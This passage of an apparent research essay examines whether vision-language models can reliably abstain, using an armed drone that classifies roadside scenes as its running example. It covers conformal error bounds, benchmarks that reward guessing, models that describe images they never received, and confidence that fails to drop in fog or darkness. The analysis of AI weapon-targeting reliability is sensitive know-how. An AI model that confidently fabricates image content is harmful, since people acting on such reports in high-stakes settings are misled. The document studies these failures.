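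The upper bound allows for luck. Suppose 100 scenes pass a threshold and the model gets them all right. A model with a true error rate of 2% would do this about 13% of the time, so the clean record doesn't show that the error rate is zero. The method sets the bound at the error rate r that would give a clean record only 10% of the time. Solving (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ = 0.1 gives 2.3%. Trying 17 thresholds gives 17 chances of a lucky result, so the method divides the 10% among them, which raises the bound for the same clean record to about 5%.

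The resulting guarantee is that, with at least 90% probability over the choice of calibration scenes, the selective risk on future scenes is no higher than the target, as long as those scenes come from the same source as the calibration scenes. The usual technical condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally probable (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025, *Classification with Reject Option*). Xu and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that all the scenes are independent draws from one source. In practice, if someone shuffled the calibration scenes and the mission scenes together, they should have no statistical way to tell the two sets apart.

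Buyers should also check which error rate a supplier has guaranteed. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues study systems that choose between two labels, such as "repair crew" and "bomb team". For each label, the system measures how unusual the scene would be compared with earlier examples if that label were right, and rejects the label if the scene would be too unusual. The system acts only when exactly one label remains. If both remain, the scene is ambiguous, and if neither does, the scene resembles nothing familiar.

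A 5% error setting means that the true label is missing from the kept labels in 5% of all scenes. The error rate in the scenes where the system acts can be higher, because keeping both labels never counts as an error and all the errors therefore fall on the other scenes. If the system keeps both labels in half the scenes and exactly one in the other half, its error rate when it acts is 0.05 / 0.5, or 10%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that several earlier papers had got this rate wrong.

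### Where the guarantee stops

A guarantee about the average error rate does not apply to any particular scene. Suppose the drone misreads 2% of the daylight scenes it accepts and 25% of the dusk scenes it accepts. If one accepted scene in ten is at dusk, the average error rate is 4.3%, which satisfies a guarantee of "at most 5%". But the three men are digging at dusk, when the error rate is 25%, and the guarantee would not hold on a mission flown entirely at dusk.

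In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured this failure on multiple-choice questions without images. After they changed the mix of question groups, the standard method exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. They then calibrated a separate threshold for each group, with broader groups as a fallback. On the easier of two tests, this removed the violations for two of the three models but reduced their coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder test, those two models either abstained on every question or still exceeded the limit in some group.

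Separate thresholds would help the drone at dusk, but someone has to identify each group in advance and find enough examples of it. Salem and colleagues dropped any group with fewer than 30 calibration cases, since even a perfect record on so few proves very little. A military could plausibly collect enough dusk scenes, but it is less likely to have 30 labelled scenes of villagers burying a dead animal. There may also be many such activities that no one has listed.

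An opponent causes a different problem by choosing the scenes the model sees. Fighters who learn that the model classifies men with a certain kind of cart as a repair crew will bring one. They could also make civilians look like targets to provoke an unlawful strike. In either case, the mission's scenes no longer come from the same source as the calibration scenes, so the guarantee no longer holds, and adding more calibration scenes from that source does not restore it. Bad weather can also break this same-source condition, and later experiments with degraded images measure how far thresholds carry over.

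### Looking again before giving up

Even when its conditions hold, a guarantee can require a system to abstain most of the time. Xu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, on claims that an object was or was not in a photograph. They scored each claim by how much its probability fell when they replaced the photograph with a black image, reasoning that a claim based on the photograph should become less probable without it. To keep errors at 5% or below, the model had to abstain on 82% of the claims, even when they used the correct answers to choose the threshold.

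The model therefore has a third option, which is to examine the image again. If the score falls in a borderline range, the software crops and enlarges five sections of the image, scores the claim on each, and keeps the highest score. This can help because a man who shares one visual token with his shovel in the full frame may occupy several in an enlargement.

Looking again can also break the guarantee. A further look can raise the score of a true or false claim but never lower it, so more false claims pass the old threshold. Calibrating the threshold on the scores after the extra looks restores the guarantee. The table shows coverage on 3,000 claims, which Xu and colleagues split at random into calibration and test halves 300 times.

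| Error limit | Abstain only | Look again, new threshold | Look again, old threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14% | 6% | 47% |
| 10% | 23% | 32% | 60% |
| 20% | 28% | 42% | 80% |
| Splits in which errors exceeded the limit | none | none | all |

With the new threshold, extra looks increased coverage at limits of 10% and 20%. They reduced it at 5%, because the method was also choosing among several borderline ranges, and each extra option makes the allowance for chance stricter. A looser variant reached 32% coverage at the 5% limit but exceeded that limit in 21% of splits, about twice the permitted 10%.

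The method also worked on claims from the model's own captions. LLaVA-1.5 wrote 1,563 captions, and 20.6% of the object claims that Xu and colleagues sampled from them were false. At a 10% limit, the certified system could assert 34% of the claims, compared with 24% without the extra looks. At a 5% limit, it could assert none, with or without the extra looks. Chow's rule set an even stricter limit for the drone, 0.1%.

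In earlier work, *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) had a language model ask a VLM follow-up questions whenever the VLM's confidence was low. They accepted the original answer if the confident replies supported it. For LLaVA-1.5 with a 10% error limit, coverage rose from 25% to 45%, but the error rate also rose, from 8.2% to 11.3%. It exceeded 10% in all five setups they tested at that limit. Xu and colleagues set out to provide the formal guarantee that this method lacked.

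The right way to alter the image for a second look depends on the claim. For "the man is left of the truck", blanking the image barely helped, since both objects are present whether the claim is true or false. Xu and colleagues mirrored the image instead, which should make a true claim false, and the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77. Turning images upside down to test "above" and "below" left the AUROC at chance, probably because upside-down scenes are too unusual for the model to interpret.

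None of this helps much with an ambiguous scene. A confident misreading is never re-examined, because its score is already above the borderline range.

### Scenes unlike anything in training

A weapon could also carry a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs and defer whenever it detects one. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call the task learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, performs arbitrarily close to the best available detector, whichever unfamiliar inputs appear later.

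The task is not learnable without some restriction on what may turn up. The main obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar scenes. For example, a frame of men with a tube might show a repair crew, which is in the training data, or a type of fighter that isn't. Whether the detector should flag the frame depends on how common those fighters are, which it can't learn from any number of photographs of repair crews.

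Removing the overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for cases where no image could be both familiar and unfamiliar. It has three assumptions:

- For any input, the family of possible detectors includes one that would flag it.
- The family has limited flexibility, in a technical sense that holds for ordinary neural networks of a fixed size.
- There is no ceiling on how many different inputs a detector may accept as familiar.

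Roughly, a detector of limited flexibility has to generalize from its examples, so it accepts many inputs it has never seen, and some of these may be unfamiliar. Detection can be learnable when the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for images from a digital camera. But even in the simplest finite case, the family of detectors must include almost every possible way of dividing the images into familiar and unfamiliar, which is infeasible for images of any useful size. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) extends the negative result for non-overlapping familiar and unfamiliar inputs to a weaker standard of learning, and gives algorithms for the cases that remain learnable.

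These theorems rule out a universal guarantee, but they don't show that a particular detector will fail on a particular road. They concern classifiers with a fixed list of labels, which a VLM lacks, and they assume that training includes no unfamiliar examples. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that detectors do much better when trained on such examples, but they consider it a strong assumption that the examples will be available in advance. A military, for instance, can photograph only the civilian activities it thinks of, so its training data will omit others.

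The best reply is to restrict the domain. Fang and colleagues show that detecting unfamiliar inputs is learnable, under suitable conditions, if a clear gap separates them from familiar ones, as with handwritten digits and photographs of textures. They leave open the question of when detection can work for unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones. A radar-homing weapon such as the Harpy is close to the easy case, because few civilian objects emit anything like an air-defence radar. Repair crews and bomb teams are hard cases. The restriction has to cover what can appear in front of the weapon as well as what it is looking for. A commander may be able to find a stretch of sea without civilian ships, but can't keep a new kind of repair truck off a public road.

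### Why models guess when they could abstain

The conformal method adds a threshold without changing the model. Ideally, the model would say "I cannot tell" without one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) traces false statements partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, and the paper shows that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on that true-or-false task. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only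 once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by two of the same researchers, proved an earlier version of this result.

This does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished system. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. Later training could move a model toward this behavior, but they argue that the usual grading discourages it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scheme, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average and an abstention earns zero, so developers who tune their models for high scores are rewarding guesses.

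Their remedy is to change the scoring and state the rule in the question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the test requires. A model that is right with probability q then expects:

q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when q is greater than the stated confidence t. The penalty is 9 points for t = 0.9 and 999 points for the drone's 99.9%. This scoring scheme is Chow's rule applied to an exam.

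Whitehead and colleagues had already scored VQA models in a similar way. With a penalty of 100 points for each wrong answer, their best model scored −2,163 when it answered every question. With the trained selector, it answered 11% of the questions and scored 8. Perfect abstention would have earned it 70.

A weapon's developer could adopt such penalties without waiting for public benchmarks to change. The penalties would usefully remove the reward for guessing. But even if a wrong answer lost 999 points, a model that assigned a probability of 0.9995 to a misreading would still maximize its expected score by answering.

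## Experiments with missing images and unanswerable questions

A VLM can receive a question without its image because an upload fails, a program drops the file, or a drone's radio link loses a frame. Most of the leading models of late 2025 usually didn't detect that the image was missing, although this should be the easiest kind of missing evidence to detect.

### Questions without their pictures

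In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without attaching any. A typical question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The set, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, covering subjects such as medicine, biology, street scenes, circuit diagrams, satellite views and handwriting. The researchers used GPT-5 to sort the responses. A response passed if it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. They counted the rest as mirages, their name for confident descriptions of images the model never received.

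The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. A University of Virginia course page lists rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. Many of the invented details were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342, and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked which celestial object the image showed, one model answered Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon. Comparing these answers would have exposed the error, which was not apparent from any one of them.

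Small changes to the prompt made mirages more common. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. Models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' chat products than through their programming interfaces, but the attachment line largely removed this difference. A weapon's software would use a programming interface, and it might well send a similar line with every frame.

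OpenAI found the same failure in its own models. For its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a test of questions about charts, and measured how often a model tried to answer anyway. Some prompts required a strict output format, such as "Only output an integer".

| Model | Answered despite strict format, no image | Answered with lenient format, no image |
| --- | --- | --- |
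| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI says the newer model prioritized the format instruction over abstaining. This explains the gap between 88.8% and 54%, but not the rise from 34.1% to 54% when the format was lenient. A targeting program would also need output in a fixed format, such as "military" or "civilian", so its designers should at least allow "no image" and "cannot tell" as outputs.

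### High scores without looking

Asadi and colleagues then tested four leading models on six standard benchmarks with the images or video frames removed. The models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60 to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on medical ones.

Part of this is due to chance, because one of the medical benchmarks consists of yes/no questions. A model that scores 80% with images could keep 62.5% of that score by guessing at random without them. On most of the benchmarks, models were also instructed that they "MUST select exactly one answer", so they had no way to decline. The result therefore shows little about whether models notice a missing image, but it does show that a high score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a model used the images.

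The researchers also trained a small language model, which had 3 billion parameters and could not process images, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned patterns in how people or software had written the questions and answer options. A drone's model could learn similar patterns. If most of its training clips of men digging at night came from bomb-laying incidents, it could produce the answer from "digging" and "night" alone, and do well on test clips from the same archive.

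In a further experiment, GPT-5.1 answered questions from three benchmarks without their images, first as written and then with an added sentence saying that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. Its accuracy was lower with the added sentence on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university subjects, it did better without the sentence in 23 categories, better with it in five, and equally well in two.

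This is odd, because the model and the question were the same both times. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the warning makes the model reason cautiously from the words of the question. Without it, they think, the model proceeds as if it had an image, invents one that fits, and draws on subtler patterns in the benchmark. They infer this from the scores and did not examine the model's internals. *Mirage Probes* (2026) searches for internal traces of the difference. Since a one-sentence warning changed how the model answered, a program that detects a missing frame should report it in the prompt or, better still, not query the model at all.

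Ordinary software can easily check that a frame has arrived, but checking that it is the right frame is harder. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 VLMs on 19,004 samples from ten fields and found mirage rates of 57 to 75%. They then used a separate image model, CLIP, to measure how well each question matched its image, and withheld the VLM's answer if the match was poor. This reduced the mirage rate to 7.5%. However, the check classified only 83.5% of the samples correctly (as related image, unrelated image, or blank or noise), so a weapon using it could withhold some good answers.

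### When the picture cannot answer the question

A present but inadequate image is a harder test, and closer to the drone's usual problem. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built a benchmark of 2,079 items called MM-AQA. Of these, 553 come from MMMU, a collection of university-level questions with diagrams and other images, and the rest ask about long documents. Slightly under half of the items are unanswerable. The researchers made these by damaging answerable ones, and in the MMMU part they did so in four ways:

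- They hid much of the image, for example under 20 black rectangles covering at least 70% of it.
- They obscured the image with heavy blur, near-total darkness or thick bars.
- They rewrote the question to ask for something that the image could not show.
- They added a contradiction, or a second equally valid interpretation.

Two VLMs then checked every damaged item. The researchers accepted an item if both models judged it unanswerable, rejected it if both could still answer it, and sent disagreements to people. Human annotators confirmed that about 98% of a sample of the accepted items were unanswerable.

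The table shows results on the MMMU part. The strong instruction told the model to say "I Don't Know" if unsure and warned that errors would have extreme consequences, including the user being "imprisoned and fined." In the rows with a checker, the first copy of the model reasoned step by step, and a second copy reviewed each answer and could replace it with an abstention. Coverage and selective risk are calculated from the published percentages, counting any answer to an unanswerable item as an error.

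| System | Answerable items it got right | Unanswerable items it abstained on | Coverage | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, default | 60.7% | 1.2% | 99% | 67% |
| Claude, strong instruction | 59.7% | 41.7% | 78% | 59% |
| Claude, strong instruction and checker | 39.0% | 92.1% | 29% | 28% |
| GPT-5, default | 68.3% | 4.9% | 97% | 62% |
| GPT-5, strong instruction | 61.8% | 37.2% | 77% | 56% |
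| GPT-5, strong instruction and checker | 59.1% | 64.4% | 61% | 47% |

By default, both models answered nearly every item. The strong instruction raised Claude's abstention rate on unanswerable items from 1.2% to 41.7% and lowered its accuracy on the others by only one percentage point, so Claude must have had some usable information about which items were faulty.

The default prompt never mentioned abstaining, whereas the strong instruction permitted it and threatened bad consequences for errors, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference. The threats may have been unnecessary. In another test, the researchers told Claude to work out what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer. It abstained on 62.8% of the unanswerable items and got 64.3% of the answerable ones right, both higher than with the strong instruction. The same prompt worked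 less well on the documents, where it lowered accuracy on answerable items to 46.4%, from 67.3% with the default prompt.

The way the benchmark was made also suggests that models can recognize these faults. Many of the unanswerable items were included because two VLMs, when asked whether the items could be answered, agreed that they could not. Models from the same family then answered nearly all of these items when the prompt didn't raise that question. Madhusudhan and colleagues rightly treat this overlap as a weakness of their quality check, but it also supports their main finding.

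### What a suspicious checker costs

The checker's instructions were to look for flaws and to treat wrongly approving an answer as worse than abstaining. Compared with Claude working alone under the same instructions, the version with a checker gave about 73% fewer wrong answers to answerable questions, but also about 36% fewer right ones. It abstained on roughly half of the answerable questions. Letting the two copies of Claude argue for up to three rounds did not improve this tradeoff between avoiding wrong answers and keeping right ones.

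Even with so many abstentions, 28% of the remaining answers were wrong or unjustified. That rate partly reflects the benchmark's mix, since 46% of the items in the MMMU part are unanswerable, and a drone might encounter far fewer. But if 50 of every 1,000 frames lacked the evidence and the checker performed as it did here, it would refer about 46 of those frames to the operator, along with about 500 that did contain the answer. Reviewing the 500 would catch some misreadings, but the operator would have to go through all of them.

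Madhusudhan and colleagues combine the two skills in one number, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect system and about 0 for one that abstains at random. Claude without a checker had the highest average across both parts of the benchmark, at 0.34. They estimate that a human expert would score 0.83.

However, no one took the test to produce the human score. The researchers calculated it from published results on similar questions and assumed that experts would abstain on 98.5% of unanswerable items and never on an answerable one. Their measure also penalizes wrong answers to answerable questions. On the MMMU part, a system that abstained on exactly the right items but answered only 60% of the others correctly would score 0.64. Part of the gap between 0.34 and 0.83 therefore reflects knowledge of science rather than the ability to tell when to abstain. The gap is still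 large, even though Claude's score assumes the best prompt for each part, chosen after the results were known.

With the strong instruction and step-by-step reasoning, Claude abstained on 78.5% of the items with a rewritten question but on only 26.2% of those with a masked or cropped image. The researchers think that the model can detect a broken question from its wording, but that when the question is intact and the image is damaged, it tries to answer from the parts that remain. Each figure is based on fewer than a hundred items, but a gap of 52 points is unlikely to be chance. The roadside scene, where a truck hides two of the three men, also pairs a sensible question with a partial picture, the combination that Claude handled worst.

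Confidence ratings did not reliably identify unanswerable questions either. In another version of the test, Claude rated its confidence from 1 to 5. On the MMMU part, it gave the lowest rating to only 14 of the 253 unanswerable items. Treating every rating below 5 as an abstention caught 58.9% of them, but reduced accuracy on the answerable items to 47.7%. The researchers also asked each question ten times and counted it as an abstention if no answer had a majority. This caught 17.3% of the unanswerable items and scored −0.11, worse than abstaining at random.

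### Photographs that differ in one detail

*VB* (Tripathi, 2026) tested nine models on real photographs rather than masked diagrams. Most of the photographs were taken in student housing and nearby streets, and the models were asked questions such as "Is the room number clearly visible in this photo?" They could answer true, false or abstain, and had to report a confidence score.

Tripathi photographed each of 100 scenes again after one physical change, such as moving an obstacle or bringing the camera closer. He also reworded each false claim about the original photograph to make it true. A model that judges visibility correctly should reject the original claim about the original photograph and accept the claim after either change. The last two columns below include only scenes where the model got the original right, and abstentions count as failures.

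| Model | Abstentions (of 300) | Accuracy when it answered | Right after the photo changed | Right after the question changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 83.1% | 80.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 85.1% | 79.3% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 79.4% | 74.3% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 80.4% | 65.9% | 87.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 68.4% | 57.0% | 67.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly rejected the original claim in 85 scenes, but in 29 of them it failed to accept the same claim when the new photograph made it true. Some of its correct rejections may therefore reflect a tendency to answer no. Six of the nine models, including all five in the table, did better when the question changed than when the scene changed, and only the scene changes for a drone that asks the same question about every frame.

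All 300 items in this part of the benchmark have a definite answer that a careful human viewer could give, so every abstention was unnecessary and the items cannot test whether models abstain when they should. GPT-5 abstained on 78 items and got 189 right, while GPT-4o abstained on 16 and got 236 right. GPT-5's error rate on the items it answered was only two percentage points lower than GPT-4o's.

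The reported confidence scores varied more across the nine models than accuracy did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores were the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly as accurate, but its more confident answers tended to be slightly less accurate than its less confident ones, so using a confidence threshold to choose which cases to defer would have selected the wrong ones. The test used 100 scenes from one neighbourhood, so small differences between models don't mean much, but two versions of the same product can evidently differ greatly in how usable their confidence scores are.

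### Counting abstentions can mislead

A model can get a perfect abstention rate by never answering anything, and *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) unintentionally came close to showing this. Its benchmark has 1,500 questions about 300 images of things that don't exist. One question is what a mechanical horse consumes to keep its machinery running. Each question came with four unsuitable answers, and models could write "5" to abstain. LLaVA 7B, a small open model, abstained on at most 4% of the questions in any image category. When the researchers removed the four answers, it abstained on at least 95%.

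LLaVA also abstained on 97% of 1,000 ordinary, answerable questions under the same kind of prompt, so its increased abstention does not show that it got better at recognizing unanswerable questions. The wording may be responsible, because the prompt without answer options still told models to write an option number, and the only number it mentioned was 5. GPT-4o's abstentions also rose, from 57% to 89% on images of existing fictional characters. Some increase is plausible, since models may be more likely to choose an answer when given a list, but the same flaw in the prompt may have inflated it.

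The MM-UPD benchmark pairs each solvable multiple-choice question with an unsolvable version. According to *Dr. No* (2026), the unsolvable version may, for example, lack the right option or ask a question that doesn't fit the image. Under MM-UPD's strictest score, called dual accuracy, a model earns credit only if it answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one. A model that always abstains or always answers therefore scores zero.

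UNK-VQA makes its unanswerable items by swapping nouns, changing attributes or mismatching the scene. The multiple-choice version used in *Dr. No* includes "Unanswerable" as an option, which cues the model that a question may have no answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) criticizes many earlier benchmarks for this and reports a different flaw in TUBench, which makes some questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A simple classifier could identify those items from the image alone with over 99% accuracy.

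MoHoBench has more than 12,000 questions that the image cannot answer, and models respond in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Its developers tested 28 models. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) notes that the benchmark also assesses whether a refusal is reasonable. This is useful for deferral, because an operator who is told "the truck is blocking the view" knows to move the drone, but wouldn't know that from a bare "I don't know".

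### Who asks the question in the field?

In nearly all of these experiments, a person knew what information was missing from the image and wrote a question about it. Tripathi asked whether the room number was visible because he had photographed a scene where something blocked it. A drone system prompts its model with "What are these men doing?" for every frame, and nobody is there to add "Can you see what is behind the truck?"

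A designer could reply that software can prompt the VLM with a standard question about every frame, such as "Does this image contain enough evidence to tell what the men are doing?" Claude's results on the MMMU part support this, since telling it to list the present and missing evidence improved its abstentions without lowering its accuracy. The burden of a standard check is small compared with the harm of an error, and a weapon that used a VLM without such a check would be badly designed.

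But a general question about missing information can reveal only the gaps that matter to the model's existing interpretation. If the model identifies the men as a bomb team, it may treat a clear view of three men, a hole and a metal tube as sufficient. The child behind them is not part of that interpretation, and nothing in the question directs the model to look for one. A designer could add questions about children, repair vehicles and uniforms, but would have to foresee every omission that might matter. The benchmarks don't measure how well models identify such omissions themselves, because the benchmark designers chose what to remove.

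### Newer models

Models have improved since these tests, although the evidence is mostly indirect. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, on prompts that lacked necessary context. It scored 93.8%, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

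OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, fills routine gaps from context, asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user before consequential decisions. This behaviour is close to deferral and is sensible for office work and programming. In a weapon, it would depend on the model correctly identifying which gaps are routine, and a mirage is also a gap filled from context. None of these three results isolates missing or inadequate images, so they don't show how far the Phantom-0 rates have fallen.

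Direct evidence on images comes from models that researchers retrained. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) tested eight image-editing models and found that skill at editing did not ensure that a model would decline impossible requests. After special training, one model declined most impossible requests and rarely refused feasible ones.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) applied the same training recipe to ten base models. Before training, the models answered 45 to 88% of questions with a blank or wrong image as if they had the right one. After training, they did so for 3 to 18%, but they also unnecessarily declined some questions with valid images. None of the remaining errors involved blank images. They came from wrong images of the right kind, such as a different chest X-ray from the one the question was about. A drone would face the same problem if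 its video feed froze and kept supplying a sharp picture of the same road, taken ten minutes before the men arrived or after they had gone.

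## Experiments with fog, darkness and other loss of visibility

Fog, darkness and glare remove information gradually, so a camera can deliver a frame on time even though it shows too little to answer a question about the scene. Having a model defer when its confidence is low is safe in these conditions only if its confidence falls when its accuracy does. In tests of small models, accuracy often fell to chance while confidence barely changed. A somewhat larger model did much better in one experiment, and results for commercial models are mixed.

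### Fog measured in metres

Most tests of degraded images grade the damage from 1 to 5, which nobody can match to a weather report. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, used metres of visibility instead. They took 1,000 photographs containing vehicles or other outdoor objects, estimated the distance to each part of the scene, and added artificial fog with a standard formula. The share of an object's light that reaches the camera is:

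t = e^(−3.912 × z / V)

Here z is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. Grey light from the fog replaces the light that is lost. The typical distance in these photographs was 13.8 m. At that distance, 42% of the light gets through when visibility is 62.5 m, 3% when it is 15.6 m and 0.1% when it is 7.8 m.

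After adding the fog, the researchers drew a red box around one object per image and asked five open models to identify it from four options. The models had 2 to 5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers tested eight visibility levels, starting at 250 m and halving each time to 1.95 m. The table shows most of the results for Qwen3-VL-2B. The last two columns come from separate runs that added a fifth option, worded in one of two ways.

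| Visibility | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "the image is too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fog | 99% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 8% | 1% |
| 31.3 m | 92% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 18% | 3% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 85% | 53% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 93% | 64% |

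All five models were nearly as accurate with 62.5 m of visibility as without fog. Their advantage over guessing had halved by the time visibility fell to between 12.1 and 15.9 m, depending on the model. At 1.95 m they were all guessing, but four of them still had an average internal confidence of 0.68 to 0.84.

Fauzan and Surya call the gap a blind spot and measure its width by comparing two visibilities. One is where accuracy has fallen half-way to chance, and the other is where confidence has done the same:

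W = log₁₀(V for accuracy / V for confidence)

For Qwen3-VL-2B, accuracy reached its half-way point at a visibility of 12.4 m. Confidence had a half-way point of about 0.63, but it was still 0.81 when the test ended at 1.95 m. The blind spot therefore spans at least a factor of 6.4 in visibility (12.4 / 1.95), so W is at least 0.80. The smallest such factor among the four confident models was 6.2.

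Thicker fog would probably not have removed the blind spot. When the researchers replaced the photographs with plain grey images, the four models' average confidence was 0.69 to 0.84, above the half-way point. The fifth model, SmolVLM2, had almost no blind spot because its confidence fell along with its accuracy. But it was underconfident even in good conditions. At 62.5 m, its confidence averaged 0.70, although it was right 86% of the time.

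Internal confidence ranked Qwen3-VL-2B's answers well in light fog, with an AUROC of 0.98 at 62.5 m visibility. The AUROC was still 0.89 at 15.6 m but fell to 0.53 at 1.95 m. A model that is guessing gets some answers right by luck, and no score can identify those, so the last figure isn't really a fault in the score. For a threshold to work in thick fog, all the scores need to drop, and they didn't drop enough. At visibilities of 15.6 m and below, including a simulated underwater version of the test, a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted 4,112 of the model's 8,000 answers, and 55% of those were wrong. A threshold nearer 1.00 might have done better, since the model's average confidence without fog was 1.00.

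The five fog grades in ImageNet-C, a widely used set of image corruptions, correspond to visibilities of only 55 to 110 m. None of the five models lost more than a few points of accuracy at any of them. A developer who relied on these grades would conclude that the models cope with fog.

A model using drone images could fail in much lighter fog than these distances suggest. The formula depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility, and the models failed when visibility was roughly equal to the typical distance in the scene. For a drone 500 m from the roadside, that would be a visibility of about 500 m, which is ordinary fog. This extrapolation is rough because the fog was artificial and perfectly even, another model estimated the distances, and two of the five models were tested on only 600 and 400 of the images. No people took the test, so it is unknown whether they could still have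 seen through the fog in which the models failed.

### Why the abstain option worked, and when it didn't

At 1.95 m visibility, Qwen3-VL-2B's stated confidence was useless, but it chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" 93% of the time. As the fog thickened, all four confident models began to abstain more with this wording at about the visibility where their accuracy fell, or somewhat earlier. At 7.8 m, they abstained on 85 to 97% of the images.

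The option "I don't know" was less reliable than "the image is too unclear". The change in wording made almost no difference to Gemma-4-E2B, but Qwen3-VL-2B chose "I don't know" on only 53% of the images at 7.8 m, and on no more than 30% at any level of the underwater test. A plausible reason is that "the image is too unclear" describes the picture, so the model can match it to a grey frame much as it matches "bus" to a bus, whereas "I don't know" describes the model's own state, which the picture doesn't show. Fauzan and Surya did not test this explanation. They conclude that the option works as a cue, so its wording needs tuning like any other setting. SmolVLM2, for example, chose the "too unclear" option on 96% of the images with no fog.

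In a smaller run on 300 images, the researchers told the models to give a low confidence number if the image was too unclear, but this did not reliably lower the models' stated confidence. At 1.95 m, Qwen3-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged 0.96 with the instruction, higher than the 0.90 it gave without it.

The form of the question mattered even more than the wording of the option. In a second task, the models had to say whether the boxed object was, for example, a car. At 1.95 m the confident models answered "No" almost every time, with an average internal confidence of 0.92 to 1.00, and hardly ever used either abstain option. They may have chosen "No" when uncertain because it can also mean that no car is visible. If an armed drone's model behaved the same way, in thick fog it would confidently answer "No" to both "Is this man carrying a rifle?" and "Is this man carrying a tool?" If its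 designer had chosen the second question and treated "No" as grounds for suspicion, the drone would be more dangerous in fog.

### Severe darkness

In the two studies by Ferdous, models chose which of four dishes a photograph showed. Ferdous damaged each photograph in six ways, including darkness, glare, motion blur and heavy file compression, at three strengths. In the study of two small models, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy was at least 87% in every condition except the most severe darkness, where it fell from 99% to 22%, about the level of guessing.

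The model's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, including severe darkness, where 78% of its answers were wrong. Its internal confidence was far better at detecting errors, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99 in every condition with errors except severe darkness. Some of these figures are based on very few errors. On clean photographs the model made one mistake in 100, so the AUROC of 0.92 reflects only how that one answer ranked. In severe darkness the AUROC was 0.62, and average internal confidence fell by only 0.06 while accuracy fell by 77 percentage points. The other model, SmolVLM, also failed in severe darkness.

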